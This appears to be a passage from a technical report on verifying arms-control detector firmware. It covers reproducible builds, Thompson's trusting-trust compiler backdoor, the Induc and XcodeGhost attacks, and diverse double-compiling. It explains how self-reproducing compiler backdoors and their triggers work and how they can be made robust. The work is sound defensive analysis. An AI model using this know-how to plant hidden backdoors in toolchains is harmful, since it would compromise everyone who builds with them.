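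Lamb and Zacchiroli call timestamps by far the biggest source of unreproducible builds. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) attributed only about 15% of reproducibility failures in Nix, a large collection of software packages, to embedded build dates.

Even an innocent difference between builds can change how a device behaves. Memfault built the same small program for a microcontroller board in two folders, and one copy ran properly while the other crashed on startup. The executables contained the full paths of five source files. One folder's path was longer, which shifted the data stored after the file paths, and in the copy that crashed, a counter ended up at an address where the processor could not update it. Memfault fixed the underlying bug, which was in the source code, and then made the paths relative,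 including those in the debugging information. After that, the two executables matched.

Signatures and other secrets are harder to handle because a rebuilder cannot recreate them, but sometimes they are unnecessary. OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, used to sign its firmware with a fake key that protected nothing. Spooren (2026) reported in *Disabling fake signing of firmware images* that a new option to omit the signature had made the images for one family of processors fully reproducible.

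In other cases the secret should never have been in the build. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a genome viewer whose builds kept differing because each contained a newly generated secret. Everyone who installed the same package therefore had the same secret. Lamb and Zacchiroli doubt that anyone would have found this security flaw soon by other means.

### A worked example with a build date

Suppose the detector displays its build date when someone switches it on. The programmer writes `__DATE__` in the source code, and the C compiler replaces it with the current date as an 11-character string. The inspector builds the program on 4 December 2026, and the host builds it a day later. They use the same source and tools, but the dates in the two executables differ by one character.

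SHA-256, a widely used hash, is too long to work out by hand, but a toy hash shows the effect. The toy hash starts at 0. For each character, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the character's standard code number, and keeps only the last four digits. This example treats the date as the whole file to keep the arithmetic short.

The total is 4482 in both builds after the first five characters ("Dec" and two spaces). The next character is 4 in the inspector's build and 5 in the host's. Their codes are 52 and 53, so the totals become 8994 and 8995. The remaining five characters are the same, but each multiplication by 31 enlarges the difference.

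| Build | Date in the executable | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector, using the clock | Dec 4 2026 | 4048 |
| Host, using the clock | Dec 5 2026 | 3199 |
| Inspector, using the fixed date | Nov 20 2026 | 9801 |
| Host, using the fixed date | Nov 20 2026 | 9801 |

For the last two builds, both sides use a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which the Reproducible Builds project proposed. It gives a time in seconds since the start of 1970, and compilers that support it use that time instead of the clock. It is usually set to the time of the last change to the source code. If that was midnight on 20 November 2026 in Universal Time, both sides enter 1795132800, and their hashes match no matter when they build.

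The toy hash has only 10,000 possible values, so a host could easily find an altered program with the right hash. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Lamb and Zacchiroli would prefer that developers leave out the date, because it does not show which version of the program someone built. The date also serves no agreed requirement in the detector.

### Finding the difference

A mismatch between two hashes does not show what caused it, so the Reproducible Builds project wrote a tool called diffoscope to find the cause. Diffoscope recursively unpacks both files and any archives inside them, converts the contents to readable text where it can, and shows the lines that differ. Lamb and Zacchiroli give an example in which two builds of a documentation package differed in one generated file. Both versions of that file had the same entries in a different order, which suggested that file order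 caused the difference and that sorting would fix it.

Analysts can find differences in machine code by translating each executable into a list of instructions and comparing the lists. Memfault found the changed constant this way. An instruction loaded 100 in one build and 1 in the other, and the debugging information linked that instruction to a line in the source code.

The analysts need both executables for this, and preferably a full description of both build environments. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild programs for trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that isolate a program and can report its hash. The executable of one program, Mystikos, varied with the folder it was built in. Wilde and colleagues found the original folder's name in the published executable and used it for their own build,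 but the result still did not match, and they never found out why. They could reproduce another program, Gramine, only after its developers told them that the official release was built on a different operating system than the one in the instructions.

An inspector should not accept a difference just because it has a plausible explanation. A difference in dates is probably innocent, but a host could hide a trigger in a field that everyone expects to vary. It is safer to remove the cause of the difference and rebuild until the files match.

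Some researchers instead use tools that ignore differences they consider harmless. In a study of Python packages by Jens Dietrich and colleagues, two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. By ignoring such differences, the researchers could show that the original and rebuilt packages were equivalent in 60.2% and 78.9% of cases where the source code was equivalent. That may be good enough for ordinary software, but in an inspection it would raise the same doubts as functional comparison.

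### How well rebuilding works now

Debian tests its packages by building each one twice, in environments that differ in more than 30 ways. In the second build, for example, the clock is 18 months ahead. In a running count by Reproducible Builds for Debian's next release on ordinary 64-bit PC processors, 36,485 packages (95.4%) pass this test. Another 3.3% build but give different results, and most of the rest do not build at all.

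Debian has also made reproducibility a condition of release. Its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that new packages could no longer enter the testing branch, where the next release takes shape, unless Debian's rebuilding service could reproduce them. The rule also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that developers could apply for exceptions and that the rule depends on a second service, not on the test with deliberate variations. This second service recreates the recorded environment and tries to reproduce the packages that Debian actually ships, which is the kind of check an inspector needs.

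Much work may remain even after both sides have agreed on the build environment, as Nix shows. Nix builds each package in isolation from an exact list of everything the package needs. In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) rebuilt 29 snapshots of the Nix package collection, about 1.3 million package builds in all. Nearly all packages from any year could still be built, but only 35% came out identical in the early snapshots, compared with 93% in 2024. They conclude that identical results are achievable on a large scale, so a looser standard may be unnecessary.

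Inspectors may have to rebuild a program years after the two sides agreed on it, and by then the build may fail or produce a different binary. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, checks whether apps are reproducible when it publishes them. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, so a little over a fifth of the total either failed to build or didn't match. Missing components caused about three quarters of the build failures. Treaty partners should therefore each store a complete copy of the toolchain and libraries instead of relying on downloading them later.

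Firmware for embedded devices is the closest comparison to the detector, and its evidence is thinner but encouraging. In October 2024, Reproducible Builds' *OpenWrt* (2024) listed 930 of 969 firmware images for one family of routers as reproducible. Gingerich (2026), in *OpenWrt is reproducible! How we got there and what we learned*, a summary of a talk for an October conference, describes the whole system as having been reproducible for a few months. The Reproducible Builds project now publishes the results of rebuilding OpenWrt's firmware, so outsiders can check them.

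*Where did we fail?* (2026) covers four other embedded software projects, including Zephyr and RTEMS, two small operating systems for devices. The study reconstructed between 89.7% and 96.8% of their past builds, but it did not test whether the files were identical.

Results are much worse where developers have not deliberately tried to make their builds reproducible. Oreofe Solarin studied 2,000 software projects with recipes for Docker, a popular system for packaging programs with everything they need. Reproducible Builds reported in February 2026 that only 56% of the projects could be built, and 2.7% of those gave identical results without changes to the build infrastructure.

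The results of Wilde and colleagues are more worrying for verification, because a trusted execution environment is supposed to let outsiders check what is running. Of 115 deployments, 105 were not reproducible. In 88 cases the developers had not published the source code, a reference to compare it with, or both. Wilde and colleagues reproduced 7 of the remaining 27 from public information, and another 3 with the developers' help. Tools designed for reproducible builds made a difference. Of the 7 non-academic projects that used them, 3 were reproducible, compared with 3 of the 57 with no clearly identified build system.

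Few of the obstacles were technically hard. When Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, only one described reproducibility as a priority. The yes-or-no detector's software is far smaller than most of these programs, and a treaty could make a successful rebuild a condition of using it. Its developers would have to plan for this from the start, since it is much easier to leave a date or a signing key out of the build than to find the unknown cause of a mismatch years later.

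### When both sides use the same corrupted compiler

If the agreed compiler inserts a hidden switch into the detector's program, both sides' executables will contain it. The commitments will pass their checks, the hashes will match, and the switch will end up in the golden copy. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki, whose work Reproducible Builds summarised in June, warn more generally that rebuilding can reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing.

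Using separate computers does not protect against a compiler backdoor, because the procedure requires both sides to use the same compiler, with the same hash. If each side used its own compiler, the bit-for-bit comparison would fail even without cheating, because different honest compilers produce different output. Reviewing the compiler's source code would not reveal a trusting-trust attack, in which the hidden code exists only in the compiler's executable.

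## How a compiler can insert a backdoor that no source file shows

Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates and compile each new version with the previous one. The new executable therefore depends on both its source code and every earlier compiler in the chain, back to the first. If one of these executables was corrupt, its successors may be corrupt too, even if every line of source code is clean.

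### Surviving recompilation

Paul Karger and Roger Schell published the first description of the attack in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that they had installed "trap doors" (backdoors) by altering Multics executables directly. Customers could remove such alterations by recompiling the system, and the Air Force's contract for Multics at the Pentagon required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code for this purpose. But Karger and Schell warned in the evaluation that a trap door in the compiler could put the others back during recompilation. It could also preserve itself by recognising when the compiler was compiling itself.

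Karger and Schell planted a trap door in the Multics development system at MIT, though it was simpler than this compiler trap door, which they did not build. It was harmless unless someone changed one instruction. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Their evaluation hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. They guessed that a compiler trap door would cost perhaps five times as much as the break-ins they described, and that a foreign agent would think little of paying several hundred times as much.

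Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built the compiler version of the backdoor. His colleague Dennis Ritchie, posting as dmr, outlined it in a public message, *Joy of reproduction* (1982), and Thompson made it the subject of a prize lecture in October 1983. In the printed lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which Karger and Schell identify as their evaluation.

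### Thompson's three stages

The lecture starts with a program that prints its own source code. This sounds impossible, because the program seems to need a copy of itself inside itself, which would need another copy, and so on. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice, which also works in English:

*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

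An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. A program can likewise print its own source code, and Thompson notes that such a program can include any amount of extra text and will reproduce that too.

In the second stage, a compiler retains a fact that has been removed from its source code. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, an unprintable character with the code number 11. Suppose the developers of a C compiler want to add \v to the language. The natural source code would be, in effect, "if the program contains \v, output \v", but the existing compiler rejects this because \v is not yet defined. The developers therefore write "output 11" instead, compile, and install the result. The new compiler accepts \v, so they can replace the 11 with \v in the source code and compile again. The number 11 no longer appears in the source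 code, but each new executable gets it from the previous one.

The third stage passes on a backdoor in the same way. The corrupted compiler treats each source file according to three rules:

1. If the file belongs to the target program, add the backdoor, then translate the file.
2. If the file is the compiler's own source code, add all the hidden rules, including this one, then translate the file.
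3. Translate any other file correctly.

An attacker who used only the first rule would have to leave it in the compiler's source code, where Thompson thought even a casual reader would become suspicious. With the second rule, the attacker needs the altered source code only once. The hidden code needs the self-printing trick because it has to insert its own complete text into the new compiler.

Thompson targeted the Unix program that checks passwords at login. The corrupted compiler made it accept a fixed password as well as the real one, so he could log in as any user.

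### The original code

In March 2023, Thompson said publicly that nobody had ever asked for the code for his compiler backdoor. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, asked for it. Cox published the code in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) and ran it on an emulated copy of an early Unix. The code dates from between June 1974 and June 1975 and consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

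The hidden code works on text, which is simpler than the pattern matching deep inside the compiler that Cox had expected. As the compiler reads a file, the code looks for one line of the login program that handles the password and adds the backdoor after it. To recognise the compiler, it looks for three lines in a fixed order. One of these could easily occur in other programs, so the code ignores it unless it has already found a more distinctive line. The code also does nothing when a programmer asks to see the intermediate text, where the additions would be visible.

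The table follows Cox's test through successive generations.

| Source code | Compiler used | Executable produced | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean compiler | Honest | Honest compiler | 10,724 |
| Altered compiler | Honest | Corrupted compiler, generation 1 | 12,918 |
| Clean compiler | Generation 1 | Corrupted compiler, generation 2 | 12,918 |
| Clean compiler | Generation 2 | Corrupted compiler, generation 3 | 12,918 |
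| Clean login program | Generation 3 | Login program with the backdoor | not given |

Generations 1 and 2 differ in only six bytes, because the compiler records the name of the source file and the altered file had a different name. Generations 2 and 3 are identical, so the compiler would pass a test that many compiler developers use to find errors, in which a compiler compiles itself repeatedly and the developers check that the results match. The extra 2,194 bytes would reveal the backdoor only to someone who had a clean copy of the compiler for comparison.

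One group outside Thompson's own received a corrupted copy of the compiler: the PWB group at Bell Labs, which developed its own version of Unix. Thompson says the release was deliberate and controlled, to see whether the group would find the backdoor. The compiler grew by one byte each time the group recompiled it. *Thompson trojan put into practice* (Linderman, 2021) quotes an email in which Thompson calls the extra byte "my bug" and says the group experimented until the compiler stopped reproducing the backdoor, perhaps without ever realising what was happening. Linderman recalls that a colleague listed the names in the executable and found a subroutine that was not in the source code. Douglas McIlroy, in another message in the same source, also credits the group with finding the backdoor and says the group had taken the compiler on its own initiative.

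These are conflicting memories of events more than 45 years earlier, but in all of them the group noticed something because the attack had an avoidable flaw. Thompson did not keep the version that grew, and the one Cox ran does not have the bug. Inspectors should still recompile the compiler several times and look for growth or unexplained names, since this takes almost no effort, but a clean result is weak evidence that a careful attacker has not inserted a backdoor.

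### Triggers and fragility

The attack needs at least two triggers, one that detects the target program and one that detects the compiler. Each trigger activates a payload, the code that makes the change. The attack also depends on nobody discovering it, either in the compiler or through its effects.

Triggers are fragile because they depend on details of source code that other people may change. If someone renames a variable in the line that Thompson's code looks for, the next login program will have no backdoor. A change that breaks the compiler trigger does more damage to the attack, because the next compiler and all its descendants will be clean. Triggers can also match a program that the attacker never meant to alter. That program may misbehave, although its programmers may well assume that the compiler has an ordinary bug and work around it.

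An attacker can compensate by using several narrow triggers, each tied to a different part of the compiler. Any one of them can reinsert the whole set. Suppose each new version of the compiler has a 10% chance of breaking each trigger, independently of the others. A single trigger has a 35% chance of surviving ten versions. With five triggers, the chance that at least one survives is 88%. However, the extra triggers add code that someone might notice. An attacker who still has access to the developers' computers can also replace broken triggers.

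The fragility of these triggers would protect an inspector less than it protects ordinary users, because the joint rebuild requires both sides to freeze the exact source code and toolchain, so no later change would break the triggers. The inspector could ask for harmless changes to the detector's source code shortly before the build, such as renaming variables or reordering functions. This would defeat a trigger like Thompson's, but perhaps not one that matches code the program needs, such as the instruction that turns on the green light.

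### Induc and XcodeGhost

Two attacks on ordinary programmers' tools have infected large numbers of programs. Neither is a full trusting-trust attack, because neither makes a compiler recognise its own source code.

Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, attacked Delphi, a set of programming tools popular in Russia and Brazil. EurekaLog's *Check your Delphi’s installation* (2009) explains that an infected program, when run, looked for Delphi on the computer, added the virus's code to a copy of one library's source file, compiled the copy, and replaced the original compiled library with the result. Every program later built with that installation of Delphi contained the virus. Induc needed these infected programs to carry it from one developer's computer to another. Reinstalling Delphi removed the virus from the tools, but running an old infected program could bring it back.

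Securelist's *A short history of Induc* estimates that the virus circulated for about a year before anyone identified it, and that there may have been millions of copies. Antivirus companies had put some infected programs on their lists of safe files. Some criminals' programs for stealing bank details were also infected, because they were built with infected copies of Delphi. The security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs by 19 August 2009, according to eWeek's *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs*.

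As with Thompson's compiler, a bug led to Induc's discovery. Infected programs crashed on computers where Delphi had left behind invalid settings, for example after someone had uninstalled it. Users discussed the error on a Russian forum, and a programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, investigated and alerted antivirus companies. Securelist argues that Induc went undetected for so long because it did nothing except spread, and that any payload would have exposed it sooner. That reasoning suits criminal software, which has to steal data or send messages, but a hidden switch in a detector would do nothing visible until the inspection.

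A more harmful version followed in 2011. *Win32/Induc.C* (Lipovský, 2011) reports that this version downloaded other malicious programs, including one that stole passwords. It added two lines to the source file of a library that runs at the start of every Delphi program, compiled the library, and then restored the source file.

XcodeGhost appeared in 2015 in altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tools for building iPhone apps. Downloads from Apple were slow in China, so some developers got their copies from a file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* (2015) describes how the attackers added a file of malicious code and changed one setting of the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into an executable. The change forced the linker to include the malicious file in every app. The apps collected information about the phone and sent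 it to the attackers, and Apple's reviewers approved them for sale.

Early counts of infected apps ranged from 39 to 3,418. Apple's internal emails, which became public in a 2021 court case, listed more than 2,500 infected apps and 128 million affected customers, according to Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*. The Chinese company Tencent discovered the attack in September 2015, about six months after the altered copies of Xcode first appeared online, according to Antiy's *Analysis and Review of Xcode Unofficial Supply Chain Pollution Incident (XcodeGhost)* (2015). XcodeGhost could not copy itself into new versions of Xcode, so developers could remove it by downloading Xcode from Apple and rebuilding their apps.

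Comparing the installed files exactly with a clean copy would have exposed both attacks. EurekaLog recommended comparing Delphi's library folder with a fresh installation, and Apple's signature check reported the extra files in the altered copies of Xcode. An inspector who hashes every file in the toolchain and compares the hashes with the publisher's would catch attacks of this kind. The comparison does not help if the publisher's own compiler was already corrupt when the publisher computed the hashes.

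States have also taken an interest in compiler backdoors. A leaked abstract in The Intercept's *Strawhorse* (2015) describes a talk by researchers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the New START neutron detectors. The researchers cited Thompson's attack as their motivation and asked what US intelligence could gain by modifying a compiler or a set of development tools.

### The yes-or-no detector's toolchain

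The processor in the detector is probably too small to run a compiler, so the detector's developers would use a cross-compiler, which runs on an ordinary computer and produces machine code for a different processor. A corrupted cross-compiler could recognise the function that controls the green light and add a date check to it.

Rebuilding the cross-compiler from clean source code might not solve the problem, because it has to be compiled with the computer's ordinary compiler, which could also be corrupt. The ordinary compiler could recognise the cross-compiler's source code and insert the rule about the green light. For the backdoor to survive when the ordinary compiler is itself recompiled, that compiler would also need a rule for recognising its own source code.

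Many people could have tampered with one of these executables, including the compiler's developers, the chip manufacturer if it distributes its own version, the operators of the download server, and whoever installed the tools. A host that supplies the toolchain has the best opportunity. The inspector can reduce this risk by obtaining the same version anonymously, as Tolk suggested, and comparing its hash with that of the host's copy. A match rules out tampering limited to the host's copy, but not tampering at the publisher.

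Thompson chose the C compiler only as an example, and wrote that an assembler, a loader or a processor's internal microcode would have served as well. The lower the level, the harder the backdoor is to find. Each part of the detector's toolchain offers an opportunity:

- The assembler turns the compiler's output into machine code, so it could add the date check after an honest compiler had finished.
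- The linker decides which pieces of compiled code go into the firmware. XcodeGhost needed only one changed linker setting.
- Libraries supply ready-made code, often in compiled form. Many small processors have no circuit for dividing fractional numbers and use a library routine instead. The detector divides in every channel to compute D, so a corrupted routine could make D too small.

The inspector therefore needs to account for every tool and every piece of compiled code that contributes to the firmware, not only the compiler.

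### How likely the attack is

A host that holds the detector can load altered firmware with only brief access and no knowledge of compilers. Cox and Securelist both point out that attackers of ordinary software have much easier options than corrupting a compiler. The same is true of the host if the inspector does not check the device's memory.

However, altered firmware will fail the check once inspectors rebuild the program and properly compare the device's memory with the golden copy, so the host then has more reason to target the toolchain. The host may not need the self-reproducing step, because a compiler that recognises only the detector's firmware is enough if the inspector accepts the compiler's executable and never rebuilds it.

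A backdoor's trigger has to recognise the detector's firmware. If the two sides choose a compiler published before anyone wrote that firmware, an attacker would have had to guess what it would look like. This is a good reason to choose the toolchain early and store it under joint control. US security standards later set a similar rule, requiring developers of the most secure systems to use a compiler under strict control, and Karger and Schell trace that rule to their warning about compilers. But a host that corrupted the compiler years earlier does not have to guess if it also writes the detector's program, because it can give a function an innocent-looking name that activates the trigger. The inspector should therefore have a say in the names and layout of the source code.

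Criminals would gain little from attacking a device that exists in a few dozen copies, but a state hiding warheads might gain a great deal and could fund the work. Having so few users could also make a backdoor harder to discover. Induc came to light because it ran on many computers, some with unusual settings that exposed its bug. A trigger that matches only the detector's firmware would leave every other program unchanged, so the compiler's other users would see no sign of it.

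The firmware may be short enough for analysts to compare its machine code with the source code instruction by instruction. This would give them a fair chance of finding an unexplained date check, whichever tool had inserted it. The compiler is far too large to check this way, so inspectors would test it with a second, independent compiler, a method known as diverse double-compiling.

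## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests a suspect compiler by compiling its source code with a different compiler and then performing a second compilation. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, the result should match its executable exactly. Comparing the executables after only the first compilation doesn't work because they would differ even if neither compiler had a backdoor.

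*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation, says that the programmer Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a few sentences online in 1998, never pursued it and eventually forgot about it. Wheeler named the method and worked it out in a 2005 conference paper and then in the dissertation. The paper covered only compilers that had compiled themselves, while the dissertation also covers compilers that a different compiler produced, such as the cross-compiler for the yes-or-no detector.

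### The two compilations

The method uses four symbols:

- cA is the executable of the compiler under test.
- sA is the source code that cA supposedly came from.
- sP is the source code of cA's parent, the compiler that supposedly produced cA.
- cT is the trusted compiler, which is independent of the others.

The expression c(s, k) stands for the executable that results from compiling source code s with compiler k. The test has four steps.

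1. Repeat the original build. The testers compile sA with the parent compiler and check that the result is identical to cA.
2. Compile the parent's source code with the trusted compiler: stage1 = c(sP, cT).
3. Compile the source code of the compiler under test with that result: stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
4. Compare stage2 with cA bit for bit.

A corrupted compiler can pass the first step, which works like the control in an experiment. If the testers cannot reproduce cA in the original way, they are missing some file or setting, and they could conclude little from a mismatch in the fourth step.

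Developers often build a new version of a compiler with whatever compiler they have, then use the result to compile the same source code again, so that the released compiler is built with its own latest optimisations. The parent compiler's source code, sP, is then the same as the released compiler's, sA, and stage2 = c(sA, c(sA, cT)).

Here, "trusted" means only that the testers have good reason to believe that cT contains no hidden code that would affect this test. It can be slow and buggy, and can even contain backdoors aimed at other programs, as long as it compiles sP correctly.

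### Why an honest compiler matches

If a C program adds 2 and 2 and prints the answer, two compilers will translate it into different machine code, but both executables will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is an executable. The original parent and stage1 contain different machine code, but both carry out the instructions in sP. Given the same input, sA, they must therefore produce the same output, so stage1's output, stage2, must be identical to the parent's output, cA.

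The choice of cT affects stage1's machine code and may make stage1 run ten times slower. It does not affect stage2, because sP determines how stage2's machine code is generated.

This argument holds only if the parent is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Its source code must also avoid relying on behavior that the programming language leaves open. Suppose a C program reads a whole number, adds 1 and prints the result. The C standard guarantees that ordinary integers can hold values up to 32,767, so every compiler's version of the program turns 5 into 6. If the input is 2,147,483,648, the versions may print different answers even if every compiler is correct. A compiler with no backdoor can therefore fail the test if its source code depends on such cases.

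### A toy example

Suppose cA is its own parent. Its source code, sA, describes a compiler that produces machine code in style A, while the trusted compiler produces machine code in style T. The hashes below are made up.

In the first case, cA is honest, so it is sA in style A. Its hash is 7e41. Compiling sA with cT gives stage1, which is the same program in style T and has the hash 5b20. When stage1 runs, it follows the rules in sA and produces machine code in style A. Compiling sA with stage1 therefore gives sA in style A, with the same hash as cA, 7e41.

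In the second case, cA contains a backdoor and code that copies the backdoor into new compilers. This extra code changes cA's hash to c93f.

| Step | Honest cA | Corrupted cA |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler under test, cA | 7e41 | c93f |
| Repeat of the original build, c(sA, cA) | 7e41 | c93f |
| stage1 = c(sA, cT) | 5b20 | 5b20 |
| stage2 = c(sA, stage1) | 7e41 | 7e41 |
| Comparison of stage2 with cA | Match | Mismatch |

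The corrupted compiler passes the repeat of the original build because it adds its hidden code every time it compiles sA. It cannot do this in the next two rows, because neither compilation uses cA. Stopping after stage1 would not show whether the compiler is corrupted, because 5b20 also differs from the honest compiler's hash.

### What the proof assumes and concludes

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic, used an automated tool to find the three proofs, and checked them with a separate program.

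The main proof shows that if stage2 and cA are identical, then cA corresponds exactly to sA, meaning that cA does what its source code specifies and nothing else. The proof relies on two substantial assumptions: cT translates sP accurately, and sP describes a compiler that translates sA accurately. Under the first assumption, stage1 does what sP specifies. Under the second, stage1 therefore translates sA accurately, so stage2 corresponds to sA, and so does cA if it is identical to stage2. The testers also have to carry out both compilations as described and use a comparison program that correctly reports whether the two files are identical.

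This proof does not depend on where cA came from, so a match would be equally strong evidence even if a host had built cA in secret.

The second proof covers the risk that an honest compiler fails the check. By this proof, stage2 and cA must match if three further conditions hold: cA was produced by compiling sA with cA's parent compiler, the parent corresponds to sP, and sP gives the same output on every system involved. According to the third proof, the parent corresponds to sP if an earlier compiler translated sP accurately.

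A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match because it shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. The host may have planted a backdoor, or someone may have lost a build setting. Even a compiler that corresponds to its source code will fail the check if its developers built it with a different backdoor-free compiler and forgot to record this.

### Tests on four compilers

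The dissertation reports tests on four compilers.

| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22, with two small corrections | GCC 3.4.3 | Identical |
| Honest Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Identical |
| Corrupted Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Different, as it should be |
| C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel C++ Compiler 11.0 | Identical |

The Tiny C Compiler (tcc) is a small compiler by Fabrice Bellard. Wheeler could repeat its original build, but stage2 did not match at first, and finding the two causes took a lot of work.

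The first cause was a defect in how tcc handles some negative numbers. Many instructions for PC processors can store a constant in one byte if it lies between −128 and 127, and otherwise use four. To test whether a constant fits, tcc's source code cuts it down to one byte, expands it again and compares the result with the original. When tcc compiled this test, it left out the part of the expansion that restores the minus sign, so −36 came back as 220 and appeared not to fit. GCC compiled the test correctly, so the copy of tcc built with GCC produced a 3-byte instruction where the copy built with tcc produced a 6-byte one with the same effect. Wheeler tracked the defect down before discovering that it was already on tcc's to-do list.

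The second cause was two bytes that the source code never set. On PC processors, tcc stores one type of high-precision number in 12 bytes, although the number needs only 10. For the constant 0.0, one copy of tcc wrote twelve zero bytes, and the other wrote eleven zero bytes and one nonzero byte. Wheeler rewrote the affected source code to avoid both problems, and the files then matched.

Neither mismatch came from a backdoor, and neither had caused trouble in normal use. DDC is therefore good at finding compiler bugs, but an inspector would have had to explain two false alarms. The test also lacked full independence, because GCC was the trusted compiler and had also built the first tcc in the series. A backdoor that GCC had inserted into tcc might have appeared on both sides of the comparison.

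The researcher Wolfgang Goerigk had written the two Lisp compilers, one honest and one corrupted, to study the trusting-trust attack. Both produced the same code for a program that computes factorials, and both could reproduce themselves from the honest source code. The corrupted one misbehaved only when it compiled a small login program or the compiler itself. The stage2 executable matched the honest compiler and differed from the corrupted one, which had about 270 extra lines. These included complete copies of the honest compiler's source code, which the trigger used to recognise that code in its input. The extra lines also referred to the login program, so their purpose was obvious.

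Only this test used a compiler with a real backdoor, and that compiler was tiny. But DDC looks for a difference between two binaries and does not have to recognise hidden code, so disguising the backdoor better would not have helped the attacker.

GCC is a large compiler in everyday use. Wheeler first tried to test the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but gave up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how to rebuild it. He tested a fresh build of GCC 3.0.4 instead. Intel's compiler gave error messages on three newer versions.

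At first the results did not match. The GCC executable contains the path of the main build folder, so both builds had to use the same path. A build script also relied on an outdated form of a command. The last problem took far longer to find. GCC's build process is supposed to recompile everything at each stage, including a library of basic routines called libiberty, but the build tool compared file dates, treated the existing library as up to date and reused it. The finished compiler therefore contained some machine code from an earlier compiler, which was Fedora's GCC in the original build and Intel's compiler in the DDC build. After Wheeler forced the build process to recompile the library, all seven files matched, including the main compiler of about 6.2 million bytes.

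A leftover library is also a security problem, because it could carry a backdoor through what looks like a complete rebuild. Inspectors should check that every piece of machine code in stage2 comes from stage1.

The GCC test did not cover the assembler, the linker or the standard C library. Both builds used the same copies, so a backdoor in the assembler could have added the same hidden code to each. Testers can check these tools too by counting them as part of the compiler, but then they need the source code for all of them.

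### Later uses

The first known use of the technique outside Wheeler's own work was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler from which developers can build a whole operating system. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) describes how developers from three Linux distributions, Guix, Nix and Debian, compiled Mes with three major versions of GCC. They then compiled Mes again with each of the resulting compilers and got identical executables. Later work that started with tcc produced the same executable.

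Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence. Three of the starting compilers were versions of GCC, and the distributions share many components. A backdoor that had been in GCC for years could have affected all three builds. Reproducible Builds mentions plans to try more varied compilers, including Clang and Microsoft's C compiler.

Larger compilers are still difficult to check this way. A Guix developer compared a GCC built with GCC to a GCC built with Clang, and the two still differed after several fixes and a move to GCC 7.2. Wheeler also lists two student theses. Yrjan Skrimstad (2018) planted a trusting-trust attack in a Go compiler and detected it with DDC, using three starting compilers. Niklas Rosencrantz (2023) applied the method to an imagined theft of bitcoin.

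### Objections

Even an inspector who trusts cT has reasons not to use it for everything. It may produce slow code or code for the wrong processor, or handle only as much of the language as sP needs. Wheeler's main reason is that if the inspector relied on cT alone, an attacker who corrupted it would control everything compiled with it. With DDC, the attacker has to corrupt both cT and cA, and in matching ways.

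Štikonas (2023) makes a sharper version of this objection in *diverse double-compilation*, arguing that DDC is superfluous for anyone who has built a trustworthy compiler from a tiny starting program. Such a person can compile a second compiler with the first and use the result without comparing it with anything. Stage2 is indeed sound whenever the assumptions about cT hold, but the inspector can rarely be sure of those assumptions, and a match with cA adds evidence from a separate line of compilers. The host also has to accept the compiler, and may prefer one that is already in wide use.

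If cT is also corrupt, the test can wrongly pass. In the toy example, this happens when cT adds exactly the same hidden code as the corrupted cA, because stage2 then has the hash c93f. If cT adds different hidden code that affects the result, stage2 has a third hash that matches neither the honest cA nor the corrupted one. The danger is therefore a coordinated attack on both compilers.

The testers can make this less likely by choosing a cT that differs from cA in several respects:

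- Authorship. Ideally, cT shares no code with cA, and no version of cA has ever compiled any version of cT.
- Age. A compiler from before cA existed is unlikely to contain a trigger for it. The testers need a copy that nobody has altered since, preferably on the original discs.
- Environment. The testers can use a different processor and operating system. The stage1 compiler can run on an old workstation and still produce stage2 for a PC.
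- Form of the source code. Harmless changes to sP before the first compilation, like those suggested for the detector's program, may keep a narrow trigger from acting.

They can also repeat the test with several trusted compilers. If each of three compilers has an independent 5% chance of containing the matching backdoor, there is a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three contain it. The chances would be far from independent if a single attacker had infiltrated several compiler projects, so the variety of the compilers matters more than their number.

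DDC does not help if the backdoor is in the compiler's source code, because stage2 then contains the same backdoor as cA and the two match. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2, which quietly added calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. DDC typically could not detect such an addition, so reviewers still have to read the compiler's source code.

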